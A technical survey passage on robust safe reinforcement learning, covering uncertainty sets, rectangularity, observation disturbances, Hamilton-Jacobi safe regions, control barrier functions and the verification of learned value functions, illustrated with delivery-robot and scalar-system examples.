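Most sets start from a nominal kernel $\hat P$, the designer's best estimate, and include every kernel close to it. Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees*, measure closeness in the L1 norm, separately for each state and action:

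$$\sum_{s'}\big|P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big|\le e(s,a).$$

The worst kernel in this ball is easy to find. The adversary moves probability from the next states with the lowest future cost to the one with the highest. It can move at most $e/2$ because each shift appears twice in the sum, once where the probability leaves and once where it arrives. If the nominal slip rate is 4% and the radius $e$ is 0.02, the worst slip rate is 5%.

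Other $p$-norms limit the changes differently. The L∞ norm, for example, caps the change in each probability separately. Grand-Clément also lists the Kullback–Leibler divergence among the common choices. This divergence is infinite if an outcome has positive probability under $P$ but zero probability under $\hat P$, so a Kullback–Leibler ball around a deterministic simulator contains only that simulator.

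A contamination set mixes the nominal kernel with an arbitrary distribution $q$ over states:

$$\mathcal U_{s,a}=\{(1-\beta)\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)+\beta q\}.$$

With probability $\beta$ at each step, the adversary puts the agent in any state it likes.

None of these sets takes account of how far apart the states are. Moving a robot one centimetre off its path uses as much of an L1 budget as moving it a kilometre. Integral probability metrics can correct this. They compare two kernels by the averages they give to a chosen class $\mathcal F$ of test functions:

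$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)f(s')\Big|\le\epsilon.$$

If $\mathcal F$ contains every function with slope at most 1, this is the Wasserstein distance, and moving probability further uses more of the budget. The adversary can then raise the expected future cost by at most $\epsilon$ times the steepest slope of that cost.

In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) let the designer choose the cost $d(\hat s',s')$ of moving probability from $\hat s'$ to $s'$. The adversary can choose any kernel reachable from $\hat P$ at an average cost of at most $\epsilon$. They prove that, under mild technical conditions, the worst kernel replaces each sampled next state $\hat s'$ with $g(\hat s')$, where $g$ is the most harmful function that keeps the average cost within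 $\epsilon$.

An algorithm can collect data in one ordinary environment and shift the recorded next states when it updates its cost estimates. One neural network learns the shifts worst for the objective, and another learns those worst for safety. In the experiments, the shifts change each recorded movement by about 2% on average. The implementation applies this limit to the recorded data as a whole, so the adversary can make larger shifts in dangerous states. This is realistic, but it makes it hard to state exactly which uncertainty set the guarantee covers.

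The simplest uncertainty set is a finite list of models, such as one for a frosty day and one for a mild day, or several simulators with different friction. Each model can be realistic, and an operator can read the whole list. But the guarantee covers only the listed models, so a robot that is safe at two temperatures may be unsafe at a third.

### Disturbed actions and observations

An adversary can also interfere with what the agent does. In one method that Queeney and colleagues use for comparison, an adversary's action $b$ replaces the agent's action $a$ with a fixed probability $\alpha$, 10% by default. The next state then follows

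$$(1-\alpha)P(\cdot\mid s,a)+\alpha P(\cdot\mid s,b).$$

This is a contamination set in which $q$ must be a distribution that an available action could produce. It covers a robot that sometimes turns the wrong way, but not one whose load is heavier than expected.

Observation disturbances change what the agent sees. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, let the adversary replace the true state $s$ with any $\nu(s)$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. The agent acts on $\nu(s)$, but the environment still transitions from $s$.

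The harm depends on the policy. A policy that acts the same way everywhere is immune, whereas one that changes sharply between neighbouring states is vulnerable. Suppose that moving the observation by a distance $x$ changes the action probabilities by at most $Lx$ in total variation, which is half the L1 distance. Liu and colleagues prove that corrupting a single observation then raises the expected discounted safety cost by at most

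$$2L\epsilon\,C\left(p_s+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $C$ is the largest safety cost of one step and $p_s$ is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state next. They conclude that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states, which makes $p_s$ small. The advice is sensible, but the bound gives it little support at long horizons. At $\gamma=0.99$ the second term in the bracket is 99, and $p_s$ can add at most 1.

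The bound for an adversary that corrupts every observation is much looser. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $C=1$, no policy can have a total safety cost above 100. The bound allows an increase of more than 100 once $L\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.0025, so it is informative only for very smooth policies or very small errors.

An adversary can do damage without targeting safety. The optimal policy has the lowest $J_0$ of all policies within the limit, so any policy with a lower $J_0$ must break the limit. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker that improves the agent's performance beyond this optimum therefore makes it unsafe. An operator who watches only delivery times would not notice the violation.

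Real sensor errors often persist from one step to the next. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, model this by limiting how much the error $p_t$ may change in one step:

$$\|p_t-p_{t-1}\|\le\bar\epsilon_t,\qquad \bar\epsilon_t=\bar\epsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\|p_{t-1}\|.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a sensitivity parameter between 0 and 1. The limit loosens as errors accumulate, so an attack can build up. However, the paper's equation for the worst-case safety cost includes every action that some observation within a fixed radius could trigger, whatever the previous error was. It gives a valid upper bound for errors within that radius but does not use the link between steps.

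### Rectangular sets and the robust Bellman equation

The sets above define what the adversary may do in a single state. The modeler must also choose whether the adversary's decision in one state limits its decisions in others.

- **(s,a)-rectangular:** $\mathcal U=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal U_{s,a}$. The adversary chooses separately for each state and action.
- **s-rectangular:** $\mathcal U=\prod_s\mathcal U_s$. It chooses separately for each state, but its choices for the actions in one state may depend on each other.
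- **r-rectangular:** $P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^r u_i(s,a)\,w_i(s')$. The weights $u_i$ are fixed, and the adversary chooses each factor $w_i$ separately from its own set. A change to one factor, such as the behaviour of wet ground, affects every state that uses it.

Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that neither s-rectangularity nor r-rectangularity implies the other. By Grand-Clément's test, a set is s-rectangular if, for any two kernels in the set, combining the transitions of any group of states from one with those of the remaining states from the other always gives a kernel in the set.

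Rectangularity makes the worst case computable one state at a time. For a fixed stationary policy $\pi$ and a cost $c$, the worst-case cost from each state solves

$$v(s)=\max_{P_s\in\mathcal U_s}\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

Putting a minimum over $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ in front gives the robust Bellman equation for the best policy. Grand-Clément explains the fixed-policy equation as an MDP for the adversary. Its states are the agent's states, the adversary's action in state $s$ is the choice of $P_s$, and the objective is to maximise the agent's cost. Like any MDP of this kind, it has a stationary optimal policy, which here is a single kernel that is worst from every starting state. Repeatedly replacing $v$ with the right-hand side finds the solution.

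This also means that, with a stationary policy and a rectangular set, an adversary who may switch kernels at every step can do no more harm than one who must keep the same kernel. The set therefore protects equally against a fixed change, such as a worn wheel, and a varying one, such as gusts of wind.

A safety limit requires two such equations, one with $c_0$ and one with $c_1$, and each may have its own worst kernel.

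Without rectangularity, the equation can still have a unique solution, but $\mathcal U$ may contain no single kernel that combines the maximising choices from all states. The solution is then only an upper bound on the worst-case cost, and finding the exact value can be NP-hard. For example, a ball with one budget for the whole kernel is not rectangular, because a larger change in one state leaves less of the budget for the others. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies non-rectangular $p$-norm sets for which the usual contractive equation is unavailable.

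### Worst cases that no environment has

This independence makes the equation work, but it also makes it pessimistic. Suppose a longer delivery route crosses two footbridges, and the wind blows from one of two directions, icing the bridge that faces it. The slip rate is 10% on the icy bridge and 2% on the sheltered one, so the expected number of slips per trip is 0.12 in either wind. A rectangular set that contains the kernels for both winds must also contain one in which both bridges are icy, which raises the expected number to 0.20. If the limit is 0.15, a robust method would forbid the route even though it meets the limit in both winds.

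An (s,a)-rectangular adversary can also combine worst cases within a single state. In the earlier corridor example, a robot that tosses a coin loses 2 minutes on average. If the adversary can choose separately for each action, it blocks corridor A if the robot enters A and corridor B if it enters B. The robot then always loses 4 minutes, and tossing a coin doesn't help. This is why (s,a)-rectangular problems always have a deterministic optimal policy, while s-rectangular ones may need a randomized one.

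To remedy this, the designer can build known shared causes into the uncertainty set. *Robust Markov Decision Process* proposes the factor model because s-rectangular sets cannot relate the transitions of different states. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) combines the two structures, so that some states share factors while the adversary chooses transitions separately for each of the others. For the two footbridges, however, a factor for each bridge would still allow both to be icy. The designer would have to rule out that combination explicitly, and the set would no longer be rectangular.

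### When robustness amounts to a shorter horizon

One case of contamination sets has a simple answer. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues, 2024) derives it as follows, with the paper's rewards translated into costs.

1. The adversary's best use of $q$ is to send the agent to the most expensive state. For a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$, each cost therefore satisfies
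$$v_i(s)=c_i(s,a)+\gamma(1-\beta)\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_i(s')+\gamma\beta\max_{s'}v_i(s').$$

2. Assume a fail state, which the agent can never leave and in which it earns nothing more towards either the objective or the constraint. Zhang and colleagues use nonnegative rewards, so the corresponding costs are zero or negative everywhere. The fail state, at zero, is the most expensive state for both costs.

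3. The maximum is then zero and the last term disappears:
$$v_i(s)=c_i(s,a)+\gamma(1-\beta)\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_i(s').$$

This is the ordinary equation for the nominal environment, with the discount factor reduced from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-\beta)$. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\beta=0.05$, the new factor is 0.9405, and the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, falls from 100 steps to about 17. Failure has the same effect as ending the episode early, so a robust agent gives less weight to later rewards because it may fail before reaching them.

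The reduction also removes the conflict between the two worst cases, because one kernel is worst for both $J_0$ and $J_1$ under every policy. This kernel sends the agent to the fail state with probability $\beta$ at each step. The robust constrained problem thus becomes an ordinary constrained MDP.

If costs are nonnegative, the fail state must incur the highest possible value of both costs at every step. Falling into the river doesn't meet this requirement if it counts as one slip and adds no further safety cost, because an adversary who wanted more slips would keep the robot moving. Zhang and colleagues also stress that the designer still uses the original $\gamma$ to set the safety limit and test the policy, and uses the smaller one only in the training calculation.

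At $\beta=0.05$, the adversary in this example gives the agent a more than 50% chance of being in the fail state after 14 steps, whatever the agent does. A designer who thinks of $\beta$ as a 5% modelling error may be asking for much more protection than intended.

### How large a set the data justify

If the nominal kernel comes from counting observed transitions, statistics can supply the radius. Chow and colleagues use the Weissman bound. For a distribution over $m$ outcomes, estimated from $n$ independent samples, it states that

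$$\Pr\big(\|P-\hat P\|_1\ge\epsilon\big)\le(2^m-2)\,e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}.$$

The set must contain the true kernel at every state and action simultaneously. Dividing the permitted failure probability $\delta$ equally among the $|S||A|$ pairs and solving for the radius gives

$$e(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)}\log\frac{|S||A|\,(2^{|S|}-2)}{\delta}},$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of samples for that pair. (Their appendix writes the failure probability as $\delta$ in the guarantee and $\delta'$ in the formula, but the two must be equal.)

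For 10 states, 4 actions and 95% confidence, the logarithm is about 13.6. The radius is then 0.165 with 1,000 samples for each state and action. Cutting it to a tenth of that, 0.0165, takes a hundred times as many samples (100,000).

If the delivery robot's estimated slip rate on the footbridge is 4%, a radius of 0.165 allows a true rate of up to 12.25%, so under the 1% limit the robot could use the footbridge on only 8% of trips. The smaller radius allows a true rate of up to about 4.8%, so the robot could use the footbridge on 21% of trips, close to the 25% that would be optimal if the estimate were exact.

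The formula scales badly because $2^{|S|}$ is inside the logarithm. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, even the larger radius of 0.165 would require about 52,000 samples for each state-action pair, or about 207 million in total.

Grand-Clément shows that a policy's true performance is at least as good as its worst case over the set with at least the probability that the set contains the true kernel. The same argument covers a safety limit. If the set contains the true kernel, the policy's true $J_0$ and $J_1$ are both at most their worst-case values, so a 95% confidence set gives at least 95% confidence that both bounds hold together. The actual confidence may be much higher, because the bounds can hold even when the set misses the true kernel.

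All of this concerns sampling error in one fixed environment. If every sample comes from a dry day, more data shrink the set around the dry-day kernel and make it less likely to include the frost kernel. Protecting against a change in the environment requires a radius or a list of models that reflects the possible changes, which cannot be determined from the old environment's data.

### Weighing disturbances instead of taking the worst

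Softer methods assign weights to the possible environments. Domain randomisation, which trains on many variations of a simulator, minimises the average cost over them. Queeney and colleagues also describe Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty, which uses a risk measure, such as the average over the worst fifth of cases, to give harmful models more weight than a plain average would.

Suppose frost occurs on 10% of days, with a slip rate of 10%, and the other days have a slip rate of 4%. Each method implies a different slip rate for planning, and hence a different use of the footbridge under the 1% limit:

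| Method | Slip rate used for planning | Trips by footbridge | Slip rate on frosty days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average over all days | 4.6% | 21.7% | 2.17% |
| Average over the worst fifth of days | 7.0% | 14.3% | 1.43% |
| Fuzzy measure, weight 0.3 for each kind of day | 8.2% | 12.2% | 1.22% |
| Worst case | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.00% |

The plain average keeps the yearly slip rate at exactly 1% if the assumed frequency of frost is right, which is enough for an operator who cares only about the yearly total. It does not guarantee that rate for each kind of day. The risk measure, which averages over the worst fifth, doesn't either, but it tolerates errors in the frequencies. It keeps the overall slip rate within 1% as long as frost occurs on no more than half of all days.

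The fuzzy measure in the table follows *Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which divides the uncertainty set into levels by distance from the nominal kernel and gives a weight to every group of levels. Unlike with probabilities, two levels together can weigh more than the sum of their separate weights. The Choquet integral then finds the worst average over all probability distributions that give each group at least its weight. In the table, each kind of day must receive a probability of at least 0.3. The remaining 0.4 goes to frost, which gives $0.3\times4\%+0.7\times10\%=8.2\%$.

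Wan and colleagues prove that their problem is equivalent to a robust constrained MDP, assuming that the weights allow the worst kernel for each cost. The equivalence would avoid the min-max calculation without weakening the guarantee. In the robot example, the assumption means allowing all the probability to go to frost, so the mild day's minimum weight would have to be zero. The method would then be exactly as cautious as the worst case, and the equivalence does not apply when the method is less cautious.

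The paper's implementation is less strict than its theory. A neural network produces the weights of the levels through a softmax, so they sum to one. Apart from a tiny numerical adjustment, the rule for combining weights then makes them ordinary probabilities, and the Choquet integral becomes a learned weighted average. For each level, the algorithm draws five samples of Gaussian noise and adds each one separately to the state, with the noise increasing from one level to the next. The cost estimates still converge for fixed weights, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the policy stays within the safety limit in every environment in the set.

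## The safe region as something to be computed

The methods described so far limit an expected total cost. Some systems need a stricter rule because a single violation is a disaster, as when a drone hits the ground. A designer can usually specify the acceptable states easily, but the agent can stay within them forever from only some of them. Finding this subset is a separate computation, and a disturbance makes it another min-max problem.

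### Rare violations and no violations

As the delivery robot example showed, an agent can meet a limit on $J_1$ despite violations if they are rare enough. $J_1$ also discounts late failures. At $\gamma=0.99$, a crash with cost 1 at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to $J_1$, so an agent that crashes at step 500 on every run still meets a limit of $b=0.01$.

If safety costs are never negative, a constrained MDP with the limit $b=0$ admits only policies that violate the rule with probability zero. Li and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in concluding that constrained MDP methods cannot reach zero violations because the cost is an expectation. Learning under that limit is difficult, however. No policy can have $J_1<0$, so Slater's condition fails and no longer bounds the multiplier. A dangerous action also adds to the cost only after its consequences occur. Ma and colleagues trained three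 standard constrained algorithms with the limit at zero, and none learned a violation-free policy in any test environment.

The alternative is to constrain every state the agent visits. Let $h(s)$ be positive in unacceptable states and zero or negative in acceptable ones. The agent must then keep $h(s_t)\le0$ at every step $t$, for every possible disturbance. Unlike a cost of 0 or 1, $h$ also measures how close the agent is to an unacceptable state before it reaches one.

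### Safe now, unsafe later

Consider a system with one state variable:

$$x_{t+1}=1.5\,x_t+u_t+w_t,\qquad |u_t|\le1.$$

The agent chooses the control $u$ and must keep $x$ within 3 of zero despite the disturbance $w$. Without control or disturbance, $x$ grows by half at every step.

Suppose first that there is no disturbance and the system starts at $x=2.5$. This state satisfies the constraint, but even full control against the drift gives 2.75 after one step and 3.125 after two, so the agent can no longer avoid a violation.

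With the best control, the state's next distance from zero is $1.5|x|-1$. This is at most $|x|$ exactly when $|x|\le2$, so an agent that starts within 2 of zero can stay there forever. From any point further out, the excess over 2 grows by half at every step until the state leaves the limits.

If the disturbance can have any size up to 0.4, the best guaranteed distance becomes $1.5|x|-1+0.4$, which is no larger than $|x|$ exactly when $|x|\le1.2$. (Close to zero, the control can cancel $1.5x$, and the disturbance then moves the state at most 0.4 from zero.) The region from which the agent can stay safe shrinks from 2 to 1.2 on each side of zero.

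A set of acceptable states is robust invariant if, in each of its states, the agent has an action that keeps the next state in the set under every allowed disturbance. The union of such sets is also robust invariant, so there is always a largest one, though it may be empty. In the example, the largest set is the interval from $-1.2$ to $1.2$.

One way to find the safe region is to compute the states from which the agent can be sure of surviving one step, then two, and so on. To survive one step under disturbance, it needs $1.5|x|-0.6\le3$, or $|x|\le2.4$. To survive two, it must be able to end the first step with $|x|\le2.4$.

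| Steps the agent can be sure to survive | Largest starting distance, no disturbance | Largest starting distance, disturbance up to 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 2.44 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 2.13 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 1.23 |
| Forever | 2.00 | 1.20 |

This calculation starts with a region that is too large and shrinks it toward the safe region. If a designer stops it early, the region still contains states from which the disturbance can eventually force a violation.

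The example also shows how sensitive the safe region can be to the assumed disturbance. If $w$ can reach $\bar w$, the largest safe distance is $2(1-\bar w)$, provided $\bar w$ is at most $2/3$. Above $2/3$, a single disturbance can push the state from zero past that distance, so no safe region remains. Raising $\bar w$ from 0.65 to 0.70 for extra caution therefore eliminates a safe region that extended to 0.7. This happens partly because the controller must choose $u$ before it knows $w$. If it could measure $w$ first, the safe distance at $\bar w=0.70$ would still be 0.6.

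### The safety value function

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a branch of control theory that computes such regions for general systems. It treats safety as a game in which the control tries to keep the worst moment of the trajectory as harmless as possible and the disturbance tries to make it worse. The safety value function is the outcome of that game:

$$V(s)=\min_{\text{control}}\;\max_{\text{disturbance}}\;\max_{t\ge0}\;h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s.$$

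The worst moment of a trajectory is either the present one or a later one. Nobody can change $h(s)$ now, so the players compete only over the rest. The agent picks $u$, the disturbance responds with $w$, and the same game starts again from the next state $s'$. Hence

$$V(s)=\max\Big\{h(s),\;\min_u\max_w V(s')\Big\}.$$

If $V(s)\le0$, this equation implies that $s$ is acceptable and that some action leads to a state with $V\le0$ under every disturbance. The states with $V\le0$ therefore form a robust invariant set. It is the largest such set, because the disturbance can force a violation from any state with $V>0$.

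For the scalar system, let $h(x)=|x|-3$, capped at 1 so that $V$ stays finite. Then $V$ is $-2.6$ when $|x|$ is at most 0.4, and $|x|-3$ when $|x|$ is between 0.4 and 1.2. When $|x|$ exceeds 1.2, the disturbance can drive the state arbitrarily far from zero, so $V=1$. At the boundary of the safe region, $V$ jumps from $-1.8$ to 1, which is hard to fit with a neural network that represents a continuous function.

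In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. Standard solvers put a grid on the state space. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million grid points and six need a trillion. This growth is the reason for using reinforcement learning.

### Policy iteration for the safe region

The recursion has more than one solution. In the scalar example, the constant function $V=5$ also satisfies it, and this solution declares every state unsafe. Li and colleagues therefore add a discount factor $\gamma_h$ just below 1. With signs reversed, because their agent maximises a safety margin, their equation is

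$$V(s)=(1-\gamma_h)\,h(s)+\gamma_h\max\Big\{h(s),\;\min_u\max_w V(s')\Big\}.$$

Repeatedly replacing $V$ with the right-hand side now shrinks errors by a factor of $\gamma_h$ each time, so there is exactly one solution. Their method finds it by alternating two steps:

1. **Evaluate.** Fix the current safety policy and solve the equation with its action in place of the minimum over $u$. The solution $V_k$ measures how badly the policy can fare against the worst disturbance.
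2. **Improve.** In each state, switch to the action whose worst-case next state has the lowest $V_k$.

Li and colleagues prove that $V_k$ never rises in any state and converges to the solution of the discounted equation. This holds because taking one step of the improved policy, then using the old values, is at least as good as following the old policy. Repeating that step can only lower the values further, until they reach those of the improved policy.

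Suppose the first policy for the scalar system opposes the drift but never uses more than 0.8 of its control. It can protect only the states within 0.8 of zero. Ending up closer to zero is always better, so the improvement step produces a policy that uses full control where necessary, and the region expands to 1.2. Unlike the survival calculation, this method approaches the answer from inside, so each intermediate region can be protected by a policy the agent already has.

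That advantage depends on $\gamma_h$. The true $V$ is at least $h$ everywhere, so putting it into the right-hand side of the discounted equation gives $(1-\gamma_h)h+\gamma_hV\le V$, and repeating the step can only lower the result. The discounted solution is therefore never above the true one, and the computed safe region can be too large. For the scalar system with $\gamma_h=0.9$, the computed boundary is about 1.42 instead of 1.2. A state at 1.4 then counts as safe, although the disturbance can push it past 3 in six steps. At $\gamma_h=0.99$ the excess is below a millionth, but this system fails quickly. A system that drifts slowly towards failure needs a discount factor closer to 1, because the equation gives distant violations little weight. Li and colleagues prove that the error vanishes as $\gamma_h$ approaches 1, and then assume that $\gamma_h$ is close enough to 1.

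The convergence theorem covers only problems with finitely many states and actions. For continuous systems, Li and colleagues train separate networks for the value function, the safety policy and the disturbance. The disturbance network replaces an exact maximum over disturbances. If it misses the worst disturbance, the computed values are too low and the safe region is again too large. They tested the method on an object moving along a line, a problem with a known answer but only two state variables. The learned boundaries were close to the true ones both with and without a disturbance.

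### Doing the task inside the region

The policy that results from this iteration stays as far from danger as it can, which is rarely useful. A delivery drone with no goal except safety would hover in the middle of the room. To do its task, an agent needs only to avoid actions that could take it out of the region. For the scalar system, an action is admissible if $|1.5x+u|+0.4\le1.2$:

| State | Admissible controls |
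| --- | --- |
| $x=0$ | $-0.8$ to $0.8$ |
| $x=0.6$ | $-1$ to $-0.1$ |
| $x=1$ | $-1$ to $-0.7$ |
| $x=1.2$ | $-1$ only |

The agent has plenty of freedom in the middle and none at the edge.

Li and colleagues enforce this restriction with a Lagrange multiplier. Let $Q_h(s,u,w)$ be the safety value after action $u$ and disturbance $w$ in state $s$, and let $Q_0(s,u,w)$ be the expected future task cost. A second policy, the task policy, minimises

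$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[Q_0(s,u,w)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[Q_h(s,u,w)\big],$$

where the averages run over recorded states and $w$ comes from the learned adversary. Dual ascent updates $\lambda$ from the average of $Q_h$.

This brings back the averaging the method was meant to avoid. In the scalar system, choosing $u=0$ at $x=0$ is very safe, with $Q_h=-2.6$, while choosing $u=-0.9$ at $x=1.2$ lets the disturbance push the state out of the region, with $Q_h=1$. If the recorded states are split evenly between these two cases, the average $Q_h$ is $-0.8$ and the multiplier falls. It would still fall if seven in ten were the unsafe case. The reported experiments ended without violations, but the single multiplier does not guarantee this.

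Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, use a separate price $\lambda(s)$ for each state, which a network learns. Spare safety in one state can then no longer pay for a violation in another. For a state outside the region, no action satisfies the constraint, so the right price is infinite. The algorithm sets it to a fixed maximum instead, which makes safety the dominant term there. The maximum has to be high enough, since otherwise a large saving in task cost can outweigh a violation. (Constraints on the worst moment of a trajectory can also have a duality gap, because that moment is not a linear function of the occupancy measure.)

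The paper's main addition is a second adversary, because safety and performance can have different worst cases. One adversary attacks the safety value and defines the safe region, while the other attacks the task cost. Inside the region, the task policy minimises its worst-case cost using only admissible actions. Outside it, where some violation may be unavoidable, the task policy copies the safety policy to make the violation as small as possible.

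A policy that uses only admissible actions stays inside the region under every allowed disturbance, including those that target performance. The second adversary should therefore improve task performance but not be needed for safety. This matches the experiments, in which a version without the second adversary stayed safe under performance attacks it had never encountered but did considerably worse at the task.

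*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* also proves that the safety policy and the task policy converge to optimal policies. The task policy may need to randomise, as in the corridor example, and can do so safely as long as every action it might draw is admissible. The safety policy never needs to randomise. The convergence proof assumes a finite, deterministic system and exact evaluation of each policy, so its guarantee does not extend to the neural version, which is an approximation.

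### Learning the boundary and the policy together

Another approach gives the region a formula with a few adjustable numbers. Ma and colleagues use this one to keep a robot away from obstacles:

$$\phi(s)=\sigma+d_{\min}^{\,n}-d^{\,n}-k\,\dot d.$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, $d_{\min}$ is the smallest safe distance and $\dot d$ is the rate of change of $d$. The region is the set of states with $\phi\le0$. When the robot approaches the obstacle, $\dot d$ is negative and $\phi$ rises, so a fast approach counts as dangerous even at a distance. The region parameters are $\sigma$, $n$ and $k$.

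The formula is a valid certificate if the agent always has an action that satisfies

$$\phi(s')\le\max\{\phi(s)-\eta,\,0\}.$$

With $\eta>0$, this condition keeps the agent inside once $\phi\le0$ and brings it back if $\phi$ is positive. Poorly chosen parameters make the condition impossible to meet in some states.

The multipliers show where that happens, because each state has its own multiplier, which stays finite if some action meets the condition and otherwise rises to its cap. Ma and colleagues prove that, at the optimal policy and multipliers, the Lagrangian equals a constant plus the cap times the average unavoidable violation. A single Lagrangian can therefore train the policy, the multipliers and the region parameters together, at the three learning speeds described earlier.

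Under assumptions on learning rates and smoothness, $\sigma$, $n$ and $k$ converge to a local optimum, where small changes to them bring no improvement. This does not guarantee a valid certificate, because the remaining violation may still be positive. Even a loss of zero would establish validity only for states in the training distribution.

Ma and colleagues therefore checked the result in two other ways. In a simple collision-avoidance problem, they searched for states where no action met the condition, and found very little overlap with the states the agent visited. They also compared slices of the learned region with the largest invariant set computed by a Hamilton-Jacobi solver. The learned region lay inside this set but did not fill it, whereas the region defined by a hand-designed formula included states from which a collision was inevitable. Their model has no disturbance, so neither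 check establishes a robust invariant set.

### Robust barrier functions

Control barrier functions are a related kind of certificate. They limit how quickly the agent may use up its safety margin, so that it starts to correct its course before it reaches the boundary. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* proves that the safety value function is itself a barrier function for the largest robust invariant set. In cost form, and with a fixed fraction $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 for simplicity, the agent may take any action with

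$$\max_w Q_h(s,u,w)\le\kappa\,V(s).$$

At $\kappa=0.9$, a step may use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin. For the scalar system at $x=0.6$, the margin is 2.4, so the next state must be within 0.84 of zero and the control must be $-0.46$ or lower. Staying in the region would only require a control of $-0.1$ or lower. A safety filter built on this rule replaces the task policy's action with the nearest action that satisfies the rule.

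Evaluating the rule requires the worst disturbance for any action the filter might consider. An adversary trained against only one policy may respond poorly to other actions, so the researchers train another disturbance network on actions from many policies saved from several training runs. Their guarantee for the learned filter is local. If no slightly different version of the disturbance network would do more harm, the filter also holds against those nearby versions. A very different disturbance could still defeat it, and errors in the value network remain.

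*Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses an analytic method for systems in which the control enters linearly. The method adds a term that creates a buffer zone near the boundary, and it does not require a known bound on the disturbance. As the scalar example shows, any such method is limited when the control has a maximum strength, because the size of the safe region then depends on the size of the disturbance, and an unknown disturbance may be too strong for any controller.

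### When the network is wrong between samples

A learned region is trustworthy if every state in it is acceptable and the agent can stay in it. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that approximation errors can violate either condition. Training reduces the error at sampled states but doesn't guarantee that the network is correct between them.

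A small error in the learned boundary can be enough to lose the safety guarantee. Suppose a network places the boundary of the scalar system at 1.201 instead of 1.2. From $x=1$, a control of $-0.699$ then looks admissible, and the worst disturbance takes the state to exactly 1.201. From there, even with full control, the worst disturbance pushes the state to 1.2015 at the next step and beyond 3 after 19 steps. The wrongly included states make up less than 0.1% of the learned region, so a random test would probably miss them, but a task policy that benefits from operating near the boundary might enter them on every run.

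*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors in networks that learn the Hamilton-Jacobi equation directly. The standard training loss penalises errors in both directions equally. Two existing methods, DeepReach and MADR, violated the conditions for a cautious value function on 25% to 52% of sampled states. Most of these errors do not change a state's label, because $V$ still has the right sign. But in a two-aircraft collision problem, DeepReach labelled 0.2% of the unsafe states as safe, and 1.2% in a version with six state variables.

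ConDR penalises errors mainly in the dangerous direction and aims for a safety margin $\epsilon$. This reduced violations to between 1% and 3% of samples and mislabelled unsafe states to less than 0.1%. Without a term to counteract the penalty on dangerous errors, the network labelled every state unsafe, much like the constant solution of the original recursion. The margin also compensates for errors in the system model. In tests with altered aircraft speeds, collision rates stayed steady until the alteration was about as large as $\epsilon$.

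Givens and colleagues prove that if the violation of the equation is at most $\delta$ at every state and time, tightening the threshold by $\delta T$ makes the region safe for a horizon of length $T$. However, they estimate $\delta$ from 200,000 samples, and the estimate holds for 99% of the sampled domain with 99.9% confidence. The faulty strip in the scalar example would fit easily into the remaining 1%. The guarantee also ends at $T$, and a region that is safe for a limited time can be larger than one that is safe forever.

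Conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates error bounds on fresh samples, has a similar limit. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses it to tighten a learned region until, with high confidence, at most a chosen fraction of its states are unsafe. This bound is useful when a system starts from a random state in the region and then follows the safety policy. The bound is less informative when a task policy or an adversary steers the system towards those unsafe states. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) instead calibrates the point at which control passes from the ordinary controller to the learned safety policy, and derives a probabilistic guarantee for the combination.

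A deterministic guarantee has to cover the states between samples, and one way to do this is to limit the slope of the value function. If $V=-0.5$ at a tested state and the slope is at most 10, every state within 0.05 of it is also safe. The exact value function of the scalar system has no such limit, because it jumps at the boundary. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces a value function with a limited slope for tasks in which a system must reach a target safely. It also gives two methods for certifying the learned region against disturbances within a stated bound.

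Formal verification goes further and searches the whole domain for a counterexample. Yang and colleagues alternate between training and verification, adding each counterexample to the training data. They describe three obstacles. In high dimensions, counterexamples become too sparse to find easily. Training on them tends to shrink the region, sometimes until nothing is left. Verification is also slow, and can take more than two hours for a fairly small network on a system with four state variables.

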